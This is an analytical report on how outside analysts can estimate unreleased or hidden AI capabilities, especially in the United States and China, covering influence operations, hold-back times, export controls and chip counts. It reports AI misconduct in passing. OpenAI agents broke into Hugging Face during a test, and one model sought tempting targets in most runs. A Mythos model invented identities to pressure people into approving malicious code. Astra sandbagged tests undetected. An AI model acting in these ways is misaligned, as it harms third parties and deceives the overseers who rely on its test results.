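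Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, none of which originated in China. But GoLaxy's papers and OpenAI's case suggest that China was using AI for propaganda. Chinese operators may be missing from Anthropic's report because they use Chinese models.

One of the nine, run by the French advertising agency LKM Company, shows how little an operation's scale reveals about the AI it used. The agency had Claude write or rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news websites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each took about 1,000 tokens, Claude wrote some nine million tokens, less than a tenth of what UK AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 for a single attempt at their simulated network attack. Much older models could have produced the same amount of text.

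Few real people seem to have noticed the articles. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far material spreads. LKM's network was in Category Two, because its content appeared on several platforms but didn't spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with the help of a local radio station that broadcast the operation's stories every day. According to an investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group founded the station in 2017, years before Claude existed. The operation's reach is therefore mostly evidence of Russian influence over local media.

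Most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise reported in May that AI had not given propagandists any breakthrough. Both companies mainly see the material as it is being written, and Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it goes live. Social media companies see what circulates but usually not which model wrote it. Even good data on reach don't measure effect, since millions of people can hear a story without believing it.

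Experiments can measure quality and effect better because researchers can compare AI with people under similar conditions. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, working with UK AISI and the University of Oxford, published the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

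These results suggest that a capable system could hold long individual conversations with thousands of people at once, as well as fill websites with articles few people read. Some operators are already trying such conversations on a small scale. Anthropic found one who had copied a real activist's account and was using the copy to talk to the activist's contacts in Iran. These exchanges are private, so investigators who count public posts would miss them.

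The experiments don't show that a state could persuade whole populations this way, though. A researcher can find people who are willing to talk, whereas a propagandist has to get people's attention and keep them from suspecting a fake. Known operations may have had weak results because of this difficulty, in which case those results are little evidence of how persuasive the models are. The weak results also don't rule out that a state has a very persuasive system it hasn't used.

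### How much silence is worth

If investigators never see an attack or influence campaign that looks like the work of an unknown, stronger model, they might take this as a sign that no such model exists. How strong a sign it is depends on how likely they would be to see such an attack or campaign if the model existed.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden system much stronger than its public models. If it does, there is a 10% chance each year that it leaves a visible trace, such as an unfamiliar model's name in an attacker's files. If it doesn't, there is still a 2% chance of a false trace, for example when a team of very skilled people does something that looks like the work of a better model. A year passes without any trace. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the system exists is now

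P(system | silence) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.180 / 0.964 ≈ 18.7%

The numerator is the chance that the system exists and leaves no trace. The denominator adds the chance that it doesn't exist and nothing else looks like a trace. The estimate has fallen by only 1.3 percentage points, because a year with no apparent trace was very likely whether or not the system existed.

Several quiet years lower the probability further, to about 14% after five years and just under 10% after ten. But this assumes that the system has the same 10% chance of being noticed every year. In practice, a system that has stayed hidden for several years is probably well hidden, so each further quiet year should lower the probability by less than the formula implies. The rival could also build such a system in the meantime.

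A lack of traces would be stronger evidence against a hidden system if investigators were good at finding them. If a hidden system had a 50% chance of being noticed each year, one year without a detection would lower the estimated chance that it exists from 20% to about 11%. If its owners never used it in operations, investigators would have almost no chance of finding a trace there, so finding none would barely change the estimate.

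A trace would change the estimate far more than a quiet year does. With the original numbers, one trace raises it from 20% to about 56%, because a trace is five times as likely if the system exists as if it doesn't. The remaining doubt comes from false traces, which are a serious problem when the evidence is only that an attack seems too fast or skilful for public models. Investigators who recovered the attacker's files, as CrowdStrike did in the Korean case, could check which model the attacker used before raising the estimate.

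## Systems disclosed but not released

Developers announce some systems that outsiders cannot use. In 2026 American companies repeatedly described models before anyone else could try them, and some of those models never went on sale. Observers can use such announcements to estimate the hold-back time, the time between when a developer has a capability internally and when outsiders can use or test it. The estimate is usually too short, because developers rarely announce a capability on the day they discover it.

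### Why developers announce models nobody can use

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it had not released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's safety rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before and wanted to be open with the public and with security specialists. It also announced a pause on internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

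Such warnings give defenders time and sometimes specific help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine during tests, and that OpenAI was disclosing them to V8's maintainers. Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. The paper came out two days before the first customers got access, so a foreign analyst could learn from it what kinds of attack Astra can build before anyone outside could use it.

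The prestige of a result can lead a lab to disclose a model sooner. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. By 5 September the model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow speeds in a smoothly moving fluid to grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, and its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calls the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The public therefore learned of the model within 11 days of the start of its training on 28 August. The rumour turned out to concern a different result, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

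Impressive results also attract investors and recruits, whether or not the model is for sale. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* noted that the announcement came days before the company's expected filing to sell shares. Announcements also carry a risk, since The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are attractive targets for theft.

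### How long outsiders have had to wait

The earliest well-known case is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone* reports that three former medallists evaluated each solution. OpenAI said the model belonged to a separate research track and that its upcoming GPT-5 would not have the same mathematical skills. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, use the case to argue that companies increasingly keep unreleased systems that are well ahead of their public ones.

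No public product is clearly that model, so how long it was held back depends on when an equally good model became available. If the investor Deedy Das graded Kimi K3 and three other models correctly, an equally good model was available by July 2026, so the wait was at most about a year.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for general release. Fable 5, a public model from the next Mythos generation, was in Arena's ranking by 16 July. But its safeguards blocked many cyber requests, so ordinary customers still could not use the abilities that had worried Anthropic.

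OpenAI first disclosed Astra on 1 August, when it announced that an internal version had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

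The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is harder to track. In early October, OpenAI published 722 more mathematics manuscripts, which Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* describes as hundreds of AI-generated results. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled tasks without authorisation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

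| System | First public sign | Public access | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | None under its own name; similar results from public models by July 2026 | At most about 12 months | Digital Watch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None; Fable 5 by 16 July 2026, with many cyber requests blocked | At most three and a half months to Fable 5 | UK AISI, Notebookcheck |
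| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 (mathematics), 7 August (cyber warning) | From 3 September 2026, with cyber skills restricted | 33 days, or 27 from the warning | SiliconANGLE, OpenAI, Axios |
| Model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts | 8 September 2026 | None confirmed | 10 weeks if GPT-6.2 Astra is based on it, otherwise longer | OpenAI, Rojas |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | None; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | About seven weeks to its successor | Gizchina, Rojas |

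The real hold-back times are probably longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff used Astra before its launch, first under restrictions and then more widely as a coding agent. During that time the company could use the model in its own research, while rivals could only read about it.

Some of the delay was deliberate. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. A rival who took Astra's 33-day wait as typical would underestimate the wait for a model that fails its safety tests, and could overestimate it for one that raises no safety concerns.

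The launch date is also a poor guide to the most dangerous skills. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their most cyber-capable versions only to vetted users. For a Chinese agency, the hold-back time for those skills is therefore open-ended, unless the agency can get past the safeguards or someone else builds an equally capable model without safeguards.

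It is unclear what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina reported that OpenAI had dropped it, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. OpenAI published safety documentation for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, so readers could tell from the numbering that the Astra version was missing. GPT-6.2 Astra may be the same model with better safety training, or a different one.

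The evidence linking GPT-6.2 Astra to the Navier–Stokes model is no better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That is a fairly small gain for a model OpenAI would call "significantly more capable". However, the Navier–Stokes model may have improved most in mathematics, which this benchmark hardly tests.

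### What outsiders can check without the model

Mathematics suits this kind of disclosure because readers can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it. For Astra's ten results, OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts and a version of each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The published files contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step in Lean.

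These files show that the proofs work, but not how often Astra failed. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, at the prices of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Ten solutions in ten attempts would have cost at most $20,000, while ten in a thousand would have cost up to $2 million and would suggest a much less reliable model.

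OpenAI was more open about its failures in an earlier challenge, First Proof, where an internal model attempted ten problems. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct. They initially accepted another proof but later found it wrong, a mistake that a Lean check could have caught.

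The Navier–Stokes proof needed far more computing. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on it at the same time, and OpenAI had an answer 88 hours after launching the first agents. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is 1,300 times what UK AISI and CAISI allowed K3 for one attempt at their simulated network attack. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, that comes to $5.2 million, not counting the text the agents read. OpenAI's researchers also helped by giving separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, moving agents over from other problems, and passing useful ideas between groups. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can do with a strong model, a large budget and a skilled team, and a customer with an ordinary account might get much less out of the same model.

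A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters a great deal to mathematicians trying to learn from the paper, but little to a rival estimating capability, since one correct proof is enough.

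In late October OpenAI went further. It says its model proved a long-standing claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists review it. Until the proof is public, it is weaker evidence than the other proofs. OpenAI's panel of mathematical advisers objects to giving selected people early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel wants companies to publish results with Lean proofs and explain how they chose the problems, which would also help answer Willison's question.

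### What testers confirmed about Mythos Preview

Hacking skill is harder to demonstrate in public because publishing a working attack would help attackers, so outsiders depended on testers who had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview. The most useful evidence came from UK AISI, which ran the model on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

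As with K3, ten attempts are too few to show how reliable the model was, but they establish that Mythos Preview could finish such an attack. Its lead over public models lasted only weeks, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale in late April, also finished the attack in UK AISI's tests. CAISI's ExploitBench score of 57% for Mythos Preview adds evidence from a different kind of task. Both results gave a Chinese analyst evidence of Mythos Preview's skill that did not come from Anthropic, although the network had no defenders and the analyst could not repeat either test.

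Anthropic later announced, days before Astra's proofs appeared, that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Specialists can check such weaknesses as they can check a proof. The finding also suggests that the model could do more than a network simulation measures.

Even with special access, testers can measure a model's full capability only if it performs as well as it can. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on a test when told to, without the company's monitors detecting it. There is no sign that any developer has used this to deceive a government institute. But a developer could make its model look weak this way without changing the test, and the testers might mistake the result for an ordinary failure.

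### Abilities shown by accident

The July attack on Hugging Face revealed a model that OpenAI had never mentioned. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and so did an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Astra was not involved, so OpenAI had built at least two unreleased models by early August. Without the attack, outsiders might never have learned that the deactivated model existed.

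The attack is better evidence of skill than a planned test in one way, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defences, unlike the simulated network. But outsiders could not easily tell how much of the attack was the unnamed model's work rather than Sol's, and Sol was available for testing anyway. The attack also took place in a test environment, without the protections that customers face. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have stopped it.

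The incident also showed what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets nearby. Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, even though Astra is more capable at hacking. An observer who judged the models' skill by the trouble they caused would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

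In another such incident, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project, according to an article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's website. This revealed a skill at manipulating people that a test of hacking alone would not measure.

Accidents are unlikely to give a rival a steady supply of information. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as a reason to strengthen containment at every stage of training, and the company has since isolated its test environments more strictly. If these measures work, rivals will learn of fewer unreleased models this way.

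### What the law requires for internal models

The law required little of what OpenAI disclosed in August, since the company based its warning about Astra on its own safety rules. Existing laws were mostly written for models on the market.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must also evaluate these models and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, a developer could not rely on this exemption for a model above the threshold, because the preamble also says the most powerful models should always be subject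 to the relevant duties. It is less clear whether the duties apply to such a model before the developer places any version of it on the EU market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage this risk. Foreign analysts can read the frameworks but not the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may know about a dangerous internal model months before the public does.

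China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they do not require developers to disclose internal models. Chinese authorities may well learn about these models in other ways.

### Why Chinese silence is harder to read

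Chinese developers rarely announce models that outsiders cannot use. The clearest recent exceptions are Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which claimed unconfirmed olympiad scores in July. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but customers could already use the model through an API. No Chinese company seems to have published a warning about an entirely internal model, as OpenAI did.

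This may be because they have less to announce, since companies that win users by publishing models would lose much of a strong model's commercial value by holding it back. A company might also stay quiet to avoid attention from Washington or because Beijing prefers it, and outsiders cannot easily tell these reasons apart.

The difference distorts each side's view of the other. Chinese analysts hear about American systems before they can test them, which moves their lower bound on American capability closer to the frontier. But they mostly hear about successes, often from companies that want to impress investors. When a company announces that a model is "significantly more capable" than the best public one but gives no benchmark scores, a nervous government has to guess how much more capable it is and could overestimate the American lead.

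American analysts have the opposite problem, since they can test Chinese models thoroughly but get few hints about what comes next. If OpenAI stopped mentioning internal models for a year, analysts would notice and could ask why, but the same silence from a Chinese laboratory would look normal. If a Chinese laboratory started keeping its best model for the state or for its own research, American estimates based on announcements would not change.

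## Whether a state can keep its strongest AI out of sight

A state could hide its best AI by stopping a company from releasing a model, using a specialised or unfiltered version of a model the public already knows, or running its own secret programme. For each method, the table compares the information outsiders would lose with what they could still find.

| Method | What outsiders lose | What they can still find |
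|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | The weights or access to the model, and with them any independent test | The company, its chips, staff and earlier models; often the ban itself |
| Government version of a commercial model | The ability added by private data, extra computing, tools or missing safeguards | The public model, contracts, research papers, traces of use |
| Secret programme | Almost everything about the model, perhaps including its existence | Chip purchases, power use, recruitment, scientists who stop publishing, leaks |

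### Stopping a release

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic couldn't verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade agency, lists the whole order as revoked. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic or the government kept restricting Mythos by other means.

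The order hid little, because Anthropic had already announced both models, and it showed rivals which systems worried Washington. It could do more to hide future models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that American companies may become wary of showing their most capable systems for fear of government intervention. Rivals would find an unannounced model much harder to track than one the government has publicly banned.

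China was also considering restrictions. Reuters reported on 8 July that the Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access to closed and open AI models, including some not yet released, with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials also discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed letting developers publish basic tools after a simple filing, while the most sensitive models would stay in China or not be released at all.

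On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he also warned about AI's advance (The Wire China, 2026). Interconnects read his support as a sign that Beijing did not yet see much danger in publishing such models, and would act if it did. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might come to find its strongest open models too dangerous to release.

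In October the government proposed something between the two positions. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, banning six and requiring a licence for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The banned technologies include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure and adapts the code to avoid detection. A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

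- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model has reached the compute threshold, with the largest using about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four, including Kimi K3, have more than two trillion parameters. The ranking condition could cover many more, since rankings often disagree and a top-ten place in any one of them is enough. A smaller model such as GLM-5.3 might need a licence for that reason.

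The draft sets different rules for the channels that foreign observers use. According to Yicai's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026), the ministry explained that installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as exporting it, but selling access through an API, an app or a website does not. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, which it would grant more or less on filing, ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt, so K3's weights would remain available.

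If the ministry refused a licence for K3's successor, American testers could still buy access to the model, but they would be in the same position as Chinese testers of Claude.

It is unclear how automatic the licences will be. Colville asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether they will only add paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open models. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, and ChinaTalk thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) says an account linked to state television reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. So the system has not stopped open releases. On 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments, the law firm Akin still considered the scope of the controls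 unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Some companies have become more cautious in the meantime. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. They link these decisions to the draft ban but do not report that the ministry ordered them. Alibaba may also have acted for commercial reasons, since it previously sold its largest models only as hosted services.

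The cuts make Chinese scores on hacking tests less informative. If K3.1 Pro does worse than K3, Moonshot has not necessarily lost any skill. Depending on how it made the cut, it may be holding back a stronger version or may never have trained one. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training is a cheap but imperfect protection. Moonshot or a state agency could train the model on that material later, and the draft bans exporting malicious-code tools but not building them.

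### A government's own version of a public model

A government can also hide what it does with a publicly known model. On one of Anthropic's exploit tests, safeguards alone reduced the score from 98% to about 9% or less, so an agency with an unrestricted version would already have a much better hacking tool than ordinary customers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* three further ways to improve a model after its normal training.

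An agency can spend more computing on each question. One method of doing this let an open Qwen model with only four billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using far more tokens. A company with millions of customers has to limit how much computing it spends on each question, but an agency with a few hundred users could run thousands of copies of a model on a single target.

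Better software around the model also helps. Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. The GTG-1002 hackers got much of their speed from software that divided attacks among copies of Claude.

Governments also have data that no company can get, such as secret software flaws or classified weapons research. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. The Institute for Progress equates a 16-fold advantage in computing with a lead of about 13 months, and at that rate, a 1,000-fold advantage would mean more than two and a half years. But the gain would apply only to the task the data covers, and would probably be smaller if the developer had already trained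 on similar material. Goemans and colleagues think outsiders can hardly estimate the gain from secret data because they cannot see the data.

An American agency can reproduce some of these improvements by downloading K3, training it on hacking problems and connecting it to its own tools. This would give the agency a better estimate of what a Chinese agency could do than K3's public scores give. Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models. They can read announcements of partnerships between American developers and national security institutions, which Goemans and colleagues say are becoming more common, but they can learn little from them about how well the resulting systems work.

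### What military papers and purchases show

Published evidence suggests that China's military mostly adapts existing models. In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), Zoe Haver of the security firm Recorded Future examined military newspapers, research, patents, procurement records and contractors' claims. She concluded that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others.

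In a June 2024 study, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Meta's Llama 13B to analyse open sources for military intelligence. They warned that existing language models made up too much to be used directly. That December, a state-owned defence institute proposed in a patent application to train a military model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite images. Such material would be the kind of private data that Goemans and colleagues describe, but the application doesn't show that anyone built the system. Military researchers had pointed out in 2023 that state secrets are difficult to use as training data.

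One contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek. Haver did not test such technical claims, and she warns that companies selling these tools have reason to exaggerate. Even a true claim would reveal more about what the army bought than about the most capable system available to it.

More recent research concerns distillation. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well as it does. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. Another group, including researchers from two military universities, distilled several models into a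 stand-in for a system they could not inspect, then used the stand-in to develop attacks.

Cheung also describes military-linked research on removing watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer puts into a model's outputs and that can carry over to another model trained on those outputs. If this works, outsiders will find it harder to tell which abilities a Chinese model copied. But his evidence that researchers are hiding distillation is uneven. One paper he cites uses distillation to hide a backdoor in a jointly trained model, not to hide that a developer copied a rival.

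The publications are also old by the standards of AI. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so many of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. By mid-2026 anyone could download a model far better than GPT-3.5. Cheung therefore treats the papers as a minimum estimate of what China can do. The papers are better evidence of which tasks interest the military and which techniques its researchers know.

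These sources would miss a classified contract, a model developed inside a company under a confidential agreement, and researchers whom the military has told not to publish. They could also miss ordinary uses, since a unit that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on machines it already owns has bought nothing and need not publish a procurement notice. An analyst would therefore expect to find mostly adapted models whether or not a better secret model existed.

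### Whether China could be hiding something better

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios in June that China might privately have models that are "really, really good" (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). He considered it arrogant to assume the best models must be American. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast data needed to develop a competitive frontier model.

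Events since then have not settled the disagreement. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index within weeks, so Chinese developers needed less than Hamal supposed to compete near the top. But K3 does not support Stamos's suspicion, because it was a public model from a company that earns money and attention by releasing its best work. Stamos offered a reason not to be complacent, but Axios reports no evidence from him that such a system exists.

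Companies have a commercial reason not to hide their models, because they need people to use them. Interconnects explains that Chinese developers first published weights to win users, attention and feedback. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how wide use helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. By March 2026 outsiders had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company that kept its best model secret would lose much of this help, and probably some of its researchers, who want others to see their work.

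These incentives discourage long secrecy but don't prevent it. OpenAI depends on paying customers and still built an internal model that outsiders learned about only because it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A state programme would need customers even less, since the government could pay for it and use everything that public developers publish. The government can also restrict its staff, and The Straits Times has reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI researchers at private companies. If well-known researchers disappeared from conferences, an observer couldn't infer a secret project from that alone, because travel curbs would also keep them away.

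Chips are a better reason to doubt that China has a far stronger model. At the speed DeepSeek got from each chip when it trained V3, about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, a 90-day training run at the draft's threshold would need

10^26 / (3.4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 38,000 chips

where 7.8 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 90 days. This is only about 3% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. A single site would draw close to 40 megawatts, which satellites should be able to detect, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of this size. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, like those behind the largest public Chinese models, would need about 7,600 chips. At under 10 megawatts, that site would be below the limit of reliable detection.

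A programme also needs chips for work other than the final training run. V3's final run used about 4% of the chips that SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek and its parent fund could use. At that ratio, a programme with 38,000 chips for its final run would need about 950,000 in total, or most of the chips known to be in China. This estimate is probably far too high, because DeepSeek's parent also used its chips for trading and for customers, and a secret programme could skip experiments by copying published methods. But even a tenth of that would be close to 100,000, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think could stay hidden.

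This suggests that China could train a model about as large as its best public ones, and improve it for military use, without leaving much evidence. Getting well ahead of the public frontier by using more computing power would be much harder to hide. A breakthrough in algorithms could change this by reducing the number of chips needed.

A secret American programme would be easier to supply with chips than a Chinese one. In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, according to estimates Luong cites. Another estimate put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion, so the gap may be smaller. Either way, Washington could divert tens of thousands of chips with less effect on its companies than Beijing could. A Chinese analyst should therefore put less weight on a lack of visible disruption in the American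 industry.

China can get around its shortage by computing abroad, but this may become easier to trace. Under a US rule announced on 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that would give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule would help find a large programme that rents foreign machines under a company's name, but not one that uses chips already inside China.

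### Three secrets from physics and cryptography

The best-known case of an outsider detecting a scientific secret comes from the Second World War. After scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, journals filled with papers about it. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold research that might help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh, partly to see how others had responded to his discovery that uranium can split spontaneously. He found that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies had already reported on British atomic research, so his letter was not Moscow's only evidence.

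Flerov could interpret the silence because he knew the field, its main researchers and how much they normally published. An analyst could use the same approach on Chinese laboratories, which still publish many of their methods and weights. If Moonshot's researchers all stopped publishing, or expected weights never appeared, something would have changed. But the new export rules would be an innocent explanation for missing weights. The approach works less well on the leading American companies, which already withhold most details of their training for commercial reasons. And Flerov learned only that a secret project probably existed, not how close it was to a bomb.

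A state can keep a technical advance secret without leaving a noticeable gap in published research, as Britain did with public-key cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, worked out that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. American academics published equivalent ideas in 1976 and 1977 without knowing about the British work, which GCHQ acknowledged only in 1997.

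GCHQ could keep its discovery of public-key cryptography secret because a few mathematicians had made it on paper. The field had few public researchers, so there was little published work whose sudden stop outsiders might notice. A new training algorithm could also begin with a small team and a limited number of tests. GCHQ kept its discovery secret for more than 20 years, but outside researchers found the same idea within a few. AI has many more researchers working on similar problems, which makes independent discovery more likely, so a state could conceal an algorithm for decades but have an advantage from it for only months.

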